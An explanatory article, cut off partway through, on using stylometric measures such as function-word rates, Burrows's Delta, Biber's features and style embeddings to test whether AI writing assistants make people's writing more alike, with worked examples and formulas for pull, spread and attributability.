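# Using stylometry to detect homogenization of human writing by AI assistants

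## What homogenization means and what stylometry measures

Stylometry is the measurement of writing style. It turns a text into numbers, such as how often the word "of" occurs per thousand words or how long the sentences are, and compares those numbers across texts. Scholars developed it to work out who wrote anonymous or disputed works. Researchers have recently begun using it to study whether people's writing becomes more alike when they have the same few large language models polish it. These models, the systems behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Gemini, now help people write emails, articles and technical papers. *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025) puts the number of users at over 800 million.

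Homogenization means that different writers' texts become more alike. It is a property of a group, so a single essay can't show it, even if that essay sounds like a chatbot.

### The disputed Federalist Papers

In 1787 and 1788 Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published 77 anonymous newspaper essays urging New York to ratify the US Constitution. Whether Hamilton or Madison wrote 12 of them stayed in dispute for well over a century. In *Inference in an Authorship Problem* (1963), the statisticians Mosteller and Wallace used word counts to try to settle the question. They published a full account as a book in 1964.

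In 1941 Mosteller and a colleague had tried to tell Hamilton from Madison by sentence length, but the two averaged almost the same, at 34.55 and 34.59 words. Words tied to subject matter didn't separate them either, because their rates depended on the topic. Both men used "war" often when they wrote about armies and seldom when they wrote about voting. Small grammatical words did separate them. Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words, while Madison used it about once in six thousand.

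No single word settles an authorship, so Mosteller and Wallace combined 30 of them. One of their own illustrations, with invented rates, shows how. Suppose Hamilton uses "also" 0.25 times per thousand words and Madison 0.5 times, and a disputed essay of 2,000 words contains it four times. An essay of that length should have 0.5 uses if Hamilton wrote it and 1 if Madison did. The Poisson distribution, a standard formula for counts of rare events, gives the probability of seeing x uses when the expected number is m:

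P(x) = e^(−m) · m^x / x!

For four uses, the probability is 0.00158 under Hamilton and 0.0153 under Madison, or odds of about 10 to 1 for Madison. The analyst repeats the calculation for every word and multiplies the ratios together, so thirty modest ratios can produce a very large number. The analyst then multiplies the result by the odds that seemed right before counting.

The odds can also be too large, because multiplying them assumes that words occur independently, and the Poisson formula assumes that an author uses a word at the same rate from essay to essay. Mosteller and Wallace checked both assumptions. A formula that lets the rate vary cut the odds enormously, and they reduced the odds further to account for correlation between words. After these adjustments, they still attributed all 12 essays to Madison. The weakest case was No. 55, at 80 to 1, followed by No. 56 at 800 to 1.

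The attribution has held up well, though not perfectly. *Uncertainty Quantification in Bayesian Clustering* (2025) grouped the essays by their rates of 70 function words, and two of the disputed ones, Nos. 55 and 62, fell into a cluster with 43 essays known to be Hamilton's. The result for No. 55 is not very surprising, but the result for No. 62 contradicts odds that Mosteller and Wallace considered tremendous. Clustering is less suited to this purpose because it groups texts by overall resemblance and does not single out the words that best separate two known candidates. Still, it gave a different answer for these two essays using the same kind of evidence.

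### Why function words identify writers

Function words are the common grammatical words of a language, such as "the", "of" and "but". Mosteller and Wallace had expected rarer and more distinctive words to be the best evidence of authorship, and were surprised that the most ordinary ones were. Function words work well partly because they appear in every text, often enough for a stable count even in a short one, and their rates depend much less on the subject than the rates of nouns and verbs do. They also work well because writers hardly notice them. In *The Exact Analysis of Text*, his introduction to a reissue of Mosteller and Wallace's 1964 book, Nerbonne (2007) attributes the success of frequent words to unconscious habits, and credits the pair with the practice of combining many weak clues.

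In a small experiment where topic could not help identify the writer, eight Dutch literature students each wrote nine texts on fixed topics in three genres. *Authorship identification under domain shift*, a survey of the field (Wang, 2023), reports that 60 function words were enough to pick the right writer out of two in 81.5% of cases, where guessing would give 50%. But function words still depend partly on topic. The survey also describes a study of two Greek journalists in which four of ten frequent function words varied with the subject, and Mosteller and Wallace distrusted pronouns and auxiliary verbs for this reason.

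Linguists call the language habits that distinguish one person's writing an idiolect, but they still disagree about how real idiolects are. The linguist Jack Grieve, whose argument Wang sets out, holds that stylometry mostly detects writers choosing slightly different registers, or manners of writing suited to a situation. For example, one newspaper columnist tells stories and another explains, so their use of grammatical words differs. The dispute matters less for homogenization than it might seem, because if an assistant turns the storyteller's column into an explainer's, a difference between the two writers is lost whether it came from idiolect or register.

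Later stylometrists changed how they calculated stylistic similarity. Burrows's Delta computes a distance between texts from many frequent words at once, and style embeddings use features that a neural network learns.

### Attribution, verification and the problem of the editor

*Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (Suddaby and Ross, 2026) defines authorship attribution as looking for a text's author within a small pool of candidates. The Federalist problem was an attribution problem with two candidates. In authorship verification, there is only one candidate, and the analyst decides whether that person wrote the text. A teacher is doing attribution when she tries to work out which of her students wrote an unsigned essay, and verification when she compares a student's latest essay with earlier ones because she doubts the student wrote it.

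Attribution gets harder as the number of candidate authors grows. In one experiment that Wang cites, accuracy fell from about 80% with two candidates to about 11% with 145, so a success rate means little without the number of candidates. Verification doesn't choose among candidates, but it needs a threshold for how much a text can differ from a person's known writing before the analyst rejects it as theirs.

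Both tasks normally assume that one person wrote the text, which isn't true if someone else edited it. Mosteller and Wallace worried that Hamilton might have written the disputed essays and Madison heavily revised them. They thought this unlikely because Madison would have had to change an enormous amount to produce word counts so consistently like his own. But even small edits affected their figures. The book edition they used omitted one "upon" that appears in the newspaper text of No. 58. Restoring it would lower the odds for Madison by a factor of about 16, though they would remain in the millions.

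Percy Shelley contributed at least 4,000 to 5,000 of the 72,000 words in Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, according to manuscript evidence cited by Suddaby and Ross. When they grouped novels by their most frequent words, *Frankenstein* still fell among her other books. So a writer's habits can remain detectable after an editor supplies about 6% of the words. But an AI assistant asked to "improve" a text may change every sentence, and it makes the same kinds of changes for everyone who asks.

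### Why assistants have a default style

A model's default style is the style it produces when nobody asks for a particular one. It comes from how developers build assistants. They first train a base model to predict the next word in a vast body of text. Sourati and colleagues point out that a system that predicts likely continuations will favour dominant patterns of language. The developers then train the base model to imitate example answers, and usually adjust it afterwards toward answers that human raters prefer.

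The ratings affect which words a model uses. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had two versions of Meta's Llama model, one from before this later training and one from after, continue the same medical abstracts. "Nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51.4 occurrences per million words. They then showed people pairs of abstracts that differed in how many such words they contained. In 4,039 usable ratings, people preferred the version with more of them only 52.4% of the time, even though Juzek and Ward had chosen pairs that exaggerated the difference in vocabulary. They argue that training on a very large number of ratings can turn a slight preference into a fixed habit. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a related finding by Zhang and colleagues that raters favour answers that already have a high probability under the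 base model, even when the answers being compared are equally correct.

Ratings cannot fully explain the narrowing, because much of it happens before they are used. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (Nik Khah and Bahreini, 2026) collected short stories from two small model families at each stage of training. It measured the stories' predictability by the probability that an outside model gave to each successive word fragment. The stories became 7 to 9% less surprising in one family and 24 to 25% less surprising in the other, and nearly all of the drop came when the models learned to imitate example answers.

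Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, trace the sameness further back, to the base model. They added the metaphor "time is a sandwich" to a set of about a thousand training examples and then asked the trained model for metaphors about time. It did not reproduce the sandwich metaphor, and in 48 of 100 attempts it wrote that time is a river. A base model without this added training wrote "river" 87% of the time when the prompt opened with an assistant's "Sure! Happy to help." Without that opening, its metaphors varied widely. Fortier and colleagues conclude that the later training brings out and strengthens preferences the base model already has. These preferences are strong but can be changed, since the model did learn the sandwich metaphor after it was repeated five to seven times. The evidence covers only five topics, and it comes from metaphors, which are as much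 a matter of ideas as of style.

Each AI model departs from human writing in its own way, and *AI Brown and AI Koditex* (2025) concludes that there is no single "AI language". Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, found that base models match the stylistic variety of human texts better than models trained to follow instructions. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* reports that some models, on some datasets, vary more than the human texts they are supposed to match. A researcher testing whether people's writing is moving toward "AI style" therefore has to specify which model's style they mean.

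### Pull, spread and attributability

Three quantities describe what an assistant does to people's style. *Pull* is how far a text has moved from its writer's own style toward a model's default style. *Spread* is how much writers differ on a style measure, calculated for example as the variance or the average distance between pairs of writers. *Attributability* is how reliably a method can identify the writer of a text from its style.

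These three can change separately, although an assistant that makes everybody sound like itself would raise the pull and lower the other two. An invented example shows this with four writers and two features, the uses of "but" and the uses of "which" per thousand words. The model's default style is 10 and 4, and the average of the four writers is 4 and 4. The table gives each writer's own style and the result of using each of three assistants. The first assistant adds three uses of "but" to every text, the second moves each text halfway to the writers' average, and the third moves each text halfway to the model's default.

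| | Own style | Equal shift | Contraction | Halfway to model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writer A | 2, 2 | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 6, 3 |
| Writer B | 2, 6 | 5, 6 | 3, 5 | 6, 5 |
| Writer C | 6, 2 | 9, 2 | 5, 3 | 8, 3 |
| Writer D | 6, 6 | 9, 6 | 5, 5 | 8, 5 |
| Average pull | – | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Spread | 4.55 | 4.55 | 2.28 | 2.28 |
| Correctly attributed | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 | 2 of 4 |

Spread in the table is the average distance between pairs of writers. Pull is the change along the line from the writers' average to the model's default, which here is the change in "but". The equal shift brings every text closer to the model, but the writers differ from one another exactly as much as before. The contraction halves the spread without moving the average toward the model, because A and B each gain one "but" while C and D each lose one. Only the last assistant both moves the average toward the model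 and reduces the spread. It has the same pull as the equal shift and the same spread as the contraction, so a researcher would have to measure both to tell the three apart.

The choice of formula matters even in this small example. If the researcher had measured pull as the fall in each text's straight-line distance to the model, they would have reported a slight pull under the contraction, because the average distance drops from 6.36 to 6.09. But the group as a whole has not moved.

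For the last row, the method assigns each edited text to the writer whose unedited style is nearest. The equal shift moves A's text next to C's old position and B's next to D's, so the method gets both wrong although the spread has not changed. These errors come from comparing edited texts with unedited ones, and the method would identify all four writers correctly if it had samples of their edited work. Under the contraction it still gets everyone right, but only because the example leaves out the variation between a real writer's texts. Before the contraction, a text would have to differ from its writer's usual rate by two uses per thousand words to be attributed to someone else, but afterwards it would have to differ by only one.

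In *Can You Make It Sound Like You?*, Baumler, Bao and colleagues (2026) asked people to rework AI drafts in their own style. They compared the results separately with the model's drafts, each person's unassisted writing and other participants' texts, because similarity to one of these can change without a change in similarity to another. Sourati and colleagues instead base their case for homogenization on falling variance in writing complexity. This reduction in spread is homogenization in the strict sense, but it does not by itself show where the writers have converged.

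### Variety within a text, content and stance

Spread is easy to confuse with lexical diversity, which is how varied the vocabulary is within one text. A simple measure of lexical diversity divides the number of different words by the total number of words. Two 100-word letters with 80 different words each would both score 0.8, whether the writers chose the same 80 words or had hardly any in common. An assistant that replaces repeated words with synonyms could raise the lexical diversity of every text it edits while making the writers more alike, because it offers everyone the same synonyms. Conversely, a group of repetitive writers who each favor different words has low lexical diversity and a large spread.

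Style also has to be distinguished from content and from stance, which is the position a text takes on a question (for, against or neutral). "The council ought to ban cars from the high street" and "Frankly, I'd get the cars off the high street" have much the same content and the same stance, but their styles differ. Inserting "not" after "ought" in the first sentence reverses its stance but barely changes a count of its function words.

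An assistant could therefore make the style of a thousand letters to a newspaper more uniform without changing their opinions, or shift the opinions without changing the style. Sourati and colleagues compared numerical representations of each text's meaning before and after a model rewrote it, and found the two very close in most cases. This is good evidence that the subject matter survived, but weaker evidence that the stance did. A long letter can keep nearly all of its content while its only recommendation changes from "must" to "might consider".

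## Choosing style features and a distance between texts

Before measuring whether an assistant makes people's writing more alike, a researcher has to choose which features of the texts to count and how to combine the counts into a distance. These choices can decide the result. If an assistant makes people's sentence lengths more similar but doesn't change how often they use function words such as "of" and "but", a researcher who counts only function words will miss the homogenization that sentence lengths would show.

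### Words, phrases and grammar

Most studies that rely on function words take the most frequent words in the texts they are comparing instead of using a fixed list. Nearly all the words at the top of such a list are function words, but words such as "house" and "money" appear further down, so a longer list captures more about the writer and also more about the topic. Pronin and Kazartsev (2026), in *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics*, tried lists of many lengths on literary works, and their two most accurate methods performed steadily with lists of 500 to 2,000 words. An email, unlike a novel, is too short to give stable counts for that many words.

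An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words or characters. Word n-grams pick up a writer's stock phrases. When Pronin and Kazartsev compared Tolstoy with Dostoevsky on runs of three to five words, Tolstoy's typical phrases included "years ago" and "to begin pacing the room", while Dostoevsky's were built around "somehow" and "some sort of". "Somehow" is plausibly a habit of style, but pacing the room is something characters do, so word n-grams mix style with content.

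Character n-grams are short strings of letters, spaces and punctuation. They capture word endings, spelling and comma use, and even a brief email contains hundreds of these strings. In *The Assistant Erased You*, Malik and Awan (2026) used short strings of characters and words to identify which of 20 people wrote each email in a sample from the energy company Enron. They were right for 94% of the emails. Accuracy fell to 85% when they removed sign-off names and quoted text, so some of the original accuracy did not come from style.

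Part-of-speech features are counts of word classes, such as nouns, verbs and pronouns, rather than of particular words. A program labels the classes automatically. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) found that essays written with a language model had half as many pronouns as essays that people wrote alone, and 14% more nouns. It interprets the change as a move away from personal experience. Researchers can also count sequences of these labels. For example, "a quiet street" and "the new law" share no words, but both consist of an article, an adjective and a noun. *Comparing LLM-generated and human-authored news text* (2025) cites work by Shaib and colleagues in which models repeated such patterns more often than people did.

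Average sentence length failed to separate Hamilton from Madison, but an average can hide differences in how much sentence length varies. In *Contrasting Linguistic Patterns in Human and LLM-Generated News Text*, six models mostly wrote sentences of 10 to 30 words, counting punctuation marks as words, while sentence length varied more in human news articles. A parser, a program that works out a sentence's grammatical structure, can add measures such as how deeply clauses are nested. These measures are slower to compute and depend on the parser's accuracy, which tends to be highest on edited prose such as news.

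### Vocabulary measures and the length of a text

The simple measure of lexical diversity from the previous section, different words divided by total words, is the type-token ratio. Entropy measures how evenly a text spreads its use over its vocabulary:

H = −Σ p(w) · log₂ p(w)

Here p(w) is the share of the text's words that are w. Stylometrists also count the words that occur only once in a text. In "the cat saw the dog", the type-token ratio is 0.8, the entropy is 1.92 bits, and three of the four different words occur once.

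All of these measures change with the length of the text, even when the writer's habits stay the same. The type-token ratio falls as a text gets longer, because the writer keeps reusing words like "the" and "of". Entropy tends to rise, because it can't exceed about 6.6 bits in a text of 100 words but can reach almost 10 in a text of 1,000. An assistant that makes emails longer could therefore seem to reduce people's vocabulary when measured by type-token ratio and enrich it when measured by entropy.

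*LLM-as-a-Reviewer* (2026), a comparison of human and model-written reviews of scientific papers, shows how hard it is to separate repetitive language from the effect of text length. The human reviews averaged 155 words and had a type-token ratio of 0.73. The reviews by 12 models had ratios of 0.57 to 0.70, which the paper reports as a sign of more repetitive language, but they were also longer, averaging 194 to 516 words. Length alone would have produced some of the gap. It is unlikely to explain all of it, because Llama-3.3-70B had the lowest ratio even though its reviews were the shortest of any model's, averaging only 39 words more than the human ones.

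The simplest remedy is to compare samples of equal length. Another is to use a measure that depends less on length, such as MTLD, the average number of words a text runs before its type-token ratio drops below a fixed threshold. *Human vs. LLM Creativity* used MTLD and found the opposite of the reviewing study. In one group of creative texts, those written by models scored 191, those people wrote alone scored 97, and those people wrote with AI help scored 99. The diversity of a model's own vocabulary therefore does not reliably predict the diversity of texts people write with its help.

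Researchers can also test whether a finding holds among texts of similar length. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, trained a classifier on 14 features to tell generated text from human text, and lexical diversity was among the most useful. They then sorted the texts into four groups by length and retrained the classifier within each. Lexical diversity ranked first in all four, so its usefulness didn't come only from differences in length. Entropy was less consistently useful, and mattered least among the longest texts.

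### Biber's grammatical and rhetorical features

In 1988 the linguist Douglas Biber published a set of 67 features for comparing speech with writing. Most are grammatical constructions with a particular function. Contractions and first-person pronouns are typical of conversation, while nominalizations (nouns made from verbs or adjectives, like "development") are typical of prose dense with information. Biber also combined features that rise and fall together across texts into a few dimensions. The best known runs from involved, conversational language to dense, informational language.

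In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) used 66 of these features to compare people with six models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini and four versions of Llama 3. They took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 human texts, including fiction, news, academic articles and TV scripts. They gave each model the first passage and asked for 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction. They compared the model's continuation with the second human passage, so topic and genre were much the same on both sides. After they removed refusals and unusable answers, 8,290 texts remained.

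GPT-4o used present participial clauses at 5.3 times the human rate. One of its sentences has two: "Bryan, leaning on his agility, dances around the ring, evading Show's heavy blows." GPT-4o also used nominalizations 2.1 times as often as people did, and agentless passives (those that don't name who acted) about half as often. A classifier that used only Biber's features identified which of the seven sources had written a passage 66% of the time, compared with 14% for guessing. Most of its errors confused two models from the same family, and it misclassified only 4.2% of the model texts as human.

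These results are strong evidence that the models had a recognizable default style, even when given 500 words of someone else's writing to imitate. But Reinhart and colleagues compared models with people, not people with one another, so the results can't show how much writers' styles converge when they use an assistant. The features that distinguished the models' text from human writing also depended on genre. The classifiers were much less accurate on scientific abstracts written by GPT-3.5, and those trained on text from Llama's base models did no better than chance.

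Biber's features are easier to interpret than strings of characters. If students' essays lose contractions and gain nominalizations, a teacher knows what to look for. *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026) found that contractions and first-person pronouns were typical of student reports written before language models, and it notes that experts use them less than novices do. The cause of a decline in these features is therefore uncertain, since students may be relying on ChatGPT or learning to write like statisticians.

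### Burrows's Delta, worked through

After counting the features, a researcher can't simply add up the raw differences. "The" makes up about 6% of English text, so an ordinary variation in "the" would outweigh a striking variation in "upon". In 2002 the literary scholar John Burrows proposed a solution called Delta. *Testing Burrows's 'Delta'* recounts that he demonstrated it on the 150 most frequent words in verse by 25 English Restoration poets.

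Delta first converts each word's rate into a z-score, the number of standard deviations by which it lies above or below the average for a reference collection:

z = (p − μ) / σ

Here p is the word's rate in the text, μ is its mean rate in the collection and σ is its standard deviation there. Delta is the average absolute difference between the z-scores of two texts over n words:

Δ(1, 2) = (1/n) · Σ |z₁ − z₂|

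Suppose Anna and Ben have each signed a letter, and a third letter is unsigned. The table gives invented rates for four words, per thousand words of text, with z-scores in parentheses.

| Word | Reference mean | Standard deviation | Anna | Ben | Unsigned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 60 | 10 | 80 (+2.0) | 60 (0.0) | 65 (+0.5) |
| of | 30 | 4 | 22 (−2.0) | 32 (+0.5) | 28 (−0.5) |
| but | 5 | 2 | 8 (+1.5) | 4 (−0.5) | 6 (+0.5) |
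| which | 4 | 2 | 1 (−1.5) | 5 (+0.5) | 3 (−0.5) |

The unsigned letter differs from Anna's by 1.5, 1.5, 1.0 and 1.0, so its Delta from hers is 5.0 / 4 = 1.25. It differs from Ben's by 0.5, 1.0, 1.0 and 1.0, so its Delta from his is 3.5 / 4 = 0.875. Delta therefore attributes the letter to Ben. Because the total is a plain sum, the analyst can also see how much each word contributed.

Stein and Argamon point out in *A Mathematical Explanation of Burrows's Delta* that the mean μ cancels when one z-score is subtracted from another, leaving |p₁ − p₂| / σ for each word, so the reference collection affects Delta only through the standard deviations. Stein and Argamon also show that choosing the author with the smallest Delta amounts to choosing the most probable one, if words vary independently and every author's rates follow distributions of the same shape. Neither condition quite holds, and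 the second fails badly when the texts are of different kinds, so they advise using Delta only on texts of a single type.

### Why the cosine version names authors better

Anna's letter has more "the" and "but" than average and less "of" and "which". The unsigned letter has the same pattern in a weaker form, and Ben's has nearly the reverse. Delta still chose Ben, because his rates are all close to average and so are those of the unsigned letter. Cosine Delta compares the patterns instead. It treats each text's z-scores as an arrow and measures the angle between two arrows:

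Δcos(1, 2) = 1 − Σ z₁z₂ / (‖z₁‖ · ‖z₂‖)

The length of an arrow, ‖z‖, is the square root of the sum of its squared z-scores. The distance is 0 when two arrows point the same way, 1 when they are at right angles and 2 when they point in opposite directions. The unsigned letter is 0.01 from Anna's and 1.87 from Ben's, so this version attributes it to Anna.

In *Understanding and explaining Delta measures for authorship attribution*, Evert, Proisl and colleagues (2017) investigated why Cosine Delta often identifies authors better than other versions of Delta. In controlled experiments, they varied the feature scaling and the distance formula separately. Giving every text's feature vector the same length, which the cosine formula does automatically, made the decisive difference. They concluded that authors are identifiable mainly by the pattern of their deviations from average frequencies across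 many words, and much less by the size of those deviations. Pronin and Kazartsev also found Cosine Delta among the most accurate methods on novels in three languages and on 639 Russian works by 89 authors, though they note that no version is best on every collection.

But this strength in attribution makes the cosine version a poor measure of spread. Suppose an assistant halves every deviation from the average, so that Anna's "the" falls from 80 to 70 and her "of" rises from 22 to 26. Burrows's Delta between Anna and Ben correctly falls from 2.13 to 1.06, but the cosine distance stays at 1.82 because the arrows get shorter without changing direction.

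The cosine version can also show convergence where there is none. If the assistant adds three uses of "but" per thousand words to both letters, the differences between Anna's and Ben's word frequencies don't change, so Burrows's Delta stays at 2.13. The cosine distance, however, drops from 1.82 to 0.77 because both arrows now point more toward "but". A researcher testing whether writers are becoming more alike should therefore use Burrows's Delta, or another distance that preserves the size of the differences, even if the cosine version is better at identifying who wrote a text.

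### How a style embedding works

In a style embedding, a neural network learns the features from examples, whereas the researcher chooses them for Delta. In *Learning Universal Authorship Representations*, Rivera Soto, Miano and colleagues (2021) trained and tested LUAR, a widely used style embedding, on Reddit comments, Amazon reviews and fan fiction. Usernames in collections like these show which texts have the same author, so nobody has to label anything by hand.

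LUAR and similar models learn by contrast. During training, the network receives samples of writing from many people, with more than one sample from each person. It converts every sample into a list of numbers. The training program then adjusts the network so that lists from the same person become more similar and lists from different people less so. One common formula for the error that training reduces is:

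L = −ln( e^(s⁺/τ) / Σ e^(s/τ) )

Here s⁺ is the similarity between two samples by the same person. The sum covers this pair and the pairings of the first sample with other people's writing, and τ is a constant that controls how much the closest matches count. If the similarity is 0.8 for the same person and 0.2 and 0 for two others, with τ set at 0.5, the error is 0.41. If an adjustment raises the first similarity to 0.9 and leaves the others alone, the error falls to 0.34, so the program keeps the change. After very many such adjustments, the network can produce useful lists for people whose writing it has never processed.

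To use LUAR for attribution, Malik and Awan averaged the lists for each blogger's known posts, about 60 per person, into a profile. They then assigned each new post to the nearest profile. This identified the right blogger out of 50 for 82% of posts that no assistant had edited. Their character and word strings reached 81%, so the embedding isn't necessarily a better choice for accuracy on unedited text. It can draw on combinations of habits that nobody thought to count, but it's hard to tell which ones it used. It also works less well on some kinds of writing. Rivera Soto and colleagues found that what a network learned from one source carried over to some other sources but not all.

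### When topic passes for style

Contrastive training rewards any feature that helps identify an author. If a Reddit user always writes about chess, the network can recognize him by words like "bishop" and "endgame" without learning anything about his style. *Can Authorship Representation Learning Capture Stylistic Features?* (Wang, Aggazzotti and colleagues, 2023) describes separating style from content as a longstanding and possibly insurmountable problem.

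Malik and Awan ran into this problem with news articles by 25 Reuters journalists, each of whom covered a regular subject. LUAR named the right journalist for 71% of the original articles, and its accuracy fell by only one percentage point after an assistant had heavily rewritten them. The accuracy of attribution from function words fell substantially on the same articles. The assistant had changed the style but not the subjects, which were enough to identify the writers. LUAR uses more than topic, since its accuracy collapses when the words of a text are shuffled, but it can rely on topic instead of style when topic is enough to identify the author.

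A change in topics can also look like homogenization. If students could choose their own essay subjects in 2021 but all had to write about school uniforms in 2024, the later essays will be more alike on nearly any measure that includes content words. The best way to avoid this is to have the same people write on the same subjects with and without an assistant. Where that isn't possible, using function words and part-of-speech patterns reduces the effect of topic but doesn't remove it.

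### Short texts and false convergence

Suppose somebody uses "but" five times per thousand words. A 200-word email would contain it once on average, but the Poisson formula from the Federalist study gives a 37% chance that it won't appear at all. If it doesn't appear, the measured rate is zero, which is 2.5 standard deviations below the mean in the table above, even though the writer has done nothing unusual.

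This randomness can make writers seem more alike when only the length of their texts has changed. The variance observed across emails is the real variance between writers plus the variance due to chance, which shrinks as texts get longer. Suppose the real standard deviation between writers' rates of "but" is 2 uses per thousand words, a variance of 4. In 200-word emails, chance adds 25, for a total of 29. If an assistant doubles the length of every email without changing anyone's rate of "but", chance adds only 12.5, and the total falls by 43% to 16.5.

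Pooling several texts by each person and choosing features that occur often both reduce the noise. Some attribution methods are also made for brief texts. *Delta vs. N-Gram Tracing* (2018) compares Delta with one of these, n-gram tracing, which comes from forensic linguistics and checks whether the phrases in a disputed text occur anywhere in a candidate's known writing, regardless of how often.

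Cutting every text to the same length removes the bias, but Malik and Awan left their messages whole because cutting them made authors harder to identify and because assistants partly completed the fragments. A researcher who needs equal lengths to compare spread should therefore let the assistant edit the whole text, then shorten both the original and the edited version.

### A yardstick fixed on human writing

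Delta divides every difference by a standard deviation, so the result depends on which texts were used to calculate that standard deviation. Pronin and Kazartsev warn that the distance between two authors changes with the other texts in the collection. This can hide homogenization in a study meant to detect it.

In the earlier example, the standard deviation of "but" was 2 per thousand words, and Anna used it four more times per thousand words than Ben, so they were 2 standard deviations apart. Suppose an assistant halves every writer's deviation from the mean. Anna and Ben end up two uses apart, and the standard deviation among the edited texts falls to 1. If the researcher standardizes the edited texts with their own standard deviation, Anna and Ben are still 2 standard deviations apart, and the homogenization disappears from the results. If the researcher uses the standard deviation of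 the original human texts, they are 1 apart, which correctly reflects the halved difference.

Mixing edited and unedited texts in the reference collection distorts the distances less, but still distorts them. With equal numbers of each, the standard deviation of "but" is 1.58, and the distance falls from 2.53 to 1.26. The distance still halves, but both figures are too high. The words whose variation the assistant has reduced most also gain the most weight, because Delta divides by their smaller standard deviations. If the assistant also adds three uses of "but" to every text it edits, the mixture's standard deviation rises to 2.18, and both figures are too low. The distances can therefore be too high or too low, and the error changes as more people start using assistants.

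The solution is to calculate the means and standard deviations once, on human texts written before AI assistants were available, and reuse them in every later comparison. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) does this for 67 linguistic features, scaling them on human writing before adding up how much each model's texts vary. The reference texts should match the others in genre and length. They also shouldn't be much older than necessary, because style changes with time. When Pronin and Kazartsev mapped Russian works spanning three centuries, the texts tended to group by period. For most studies, the last few years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022 are a sensible choice.

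*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* divides the difference between a model's continuation and the human one by a measure of how much two consecutive passages by the same person normally differ. This is useful for judging whether a change is larger than a writer's ordinary variation, which the standard deviation between writers can't show.

### What to use for which purpose

No single combination suits every question. The table sets out reasonable choices for the main ones.

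| Purpose | Features | Measure | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether writers have become more alike | Function words, Biber's features | Average Burrows's Delta between pairs of writers | Equal text lengths and a fixed human yardstick |
| Whether texts have moved toward a model | Function words, Biber's features | Change along the line toward that model's default style, in human standard deviations | Samples of the model's own writing in the same genre |
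| Whether a writer is still identifiable | Frequent words, character n-grams, LUAR | Cosine distance | No names or signatures, and topics that don't give the writer away |
| Which habits have changed | Biber's features, part-of-speech patterns | Change in each feature's rate | A check that the genre hasn't changed |
| How varied the vocabulary is within a text | All words | MTLD, or type-token ratio at equal length | Separate reporting from spread between writers |

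A study benefits from using at least two families of features, since an assistant may affect one and not another. But the more features a researcher tests, the more will seem to change by chance. With Biber's 66 features and the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance, about three would pass even if the assistant had no effect. Reinhart and colleagues applied a stricter threshold for this reason. A researcher can also choose the main feature set and distance before looking at the edited texts, and report the remaining measures as exploratory.

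## Measuring whether edited text moves toward the model's style

After choosing features and a human baseline, a researcher needs to compare the text before and after editing with samples the model wrote by itself. Comparing only the two versions of the text would show how much it changed, but not whether it became more like the model's own writing.

### The share of the way travelled

Let h be the writer's draft, e the edited version, and m the average of the model's own texts on the same task. Each is a list of style measurements in standard deviations of human writing. The share of the way from h to m that the edit has covered is:

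share = (e − h) · (m − h) / |m − h|²

The dot means multiplying the two lists feature by feature and adding the products, and |m − h|² is the squared distance between the draft and the model. The share is 1 if the text has moved the full distance toward the model and negative if it has moved away. Any remaining movement is at right angles to the line between draft and model.

Suppose the features are nominalizations and contractions. The draft scores −1 and 1, so its writer uses fewer nominalizations and more contractions than most people. The model scores 3 and −2. The gap between them is 4 and −3, so the squared distance is 25. An assistant raises the nominalization score by 2 and leaves the contractions alone, so the share is (2 × 4 + 0 × −3) / 25 = 0.32. The text has moved 2 standard deviations, which breaks down into 1.6 along the line to the model and 1.2 at right angles to it.

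A second assistant raises nominalizations by 1.5 standard deviations and contractions by 2. It moves the text further, by 2.5, but its share is (1.5 × 4 + 2 × −3) / 25 = 0, so it has not moved the text toward the model. A study that reported only the distance between draft and edited version would rank the second assistant as more intrusive, which may well be right, but would not show that difference in direction.

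The model should write the texts behind m from the original task instructions, not from the draft. Texts based on the draft would pick up some of the writer's phrasing, which would put m too close to h. The model's texts should also match the draft in length. The researcher can easily generate and average enough of them to make chance variation in m negligible, but chance variation in h is harder to reduce because there is only one draft.

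### How chance in the draft inflates the pull

A single draft is an imperfect sample of its writer's style. Suppose a writer normally uses "but" 5 times per thousand words, and the model uses it 10 times. By chance, one of her drafts has a rate of 3 and another a rate of 7. An assistant rewrites both thoroughly but preserves her habits, which removes the chance variation. Both edited versions then have a rate of 5, her normal rate, so the assistant hasn't moved her style toward the model's.

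The formula instead gives an apparent pull of 14%. The first draft moved 2 toward a model that was 7 away, and the second moved 2 away from a model that was 3 away. Adding up the top and bottom of the formula over both drafts gives (2 × 7 − 2 × 3) / (49 + 9) = 0.14. The draft that was low by chance started further from the model, so its movement counts for more. This happens because h appears in both factors of each product in the top of the formula, and the square of its chance error is always positive.

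If V is the chance variance summed over all features and D is the true distance to the model, a true pull of zero will appear as V / (D² + V). In the 200-word emails of the previous section, the chance variance of "but" alone is 6.25 on the standardized scale. With a true distance of 5, that would produce an apparent pull of 20%. The overestimate is larger when the assistant edits heavily, because rephrasing every sentence replaces the writer's accidental word choices. Correcting two commas leaves those choices in place, so they cancel out of e − h.

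Other texts by the same writer offer a way out. If h₂ is an estimate of her style from texts that she wrote without help, the researcher can use it in one of the two factors:

share = Σ (e − h) · (m − h₂) / Σ (m − h) · (m − h₂)

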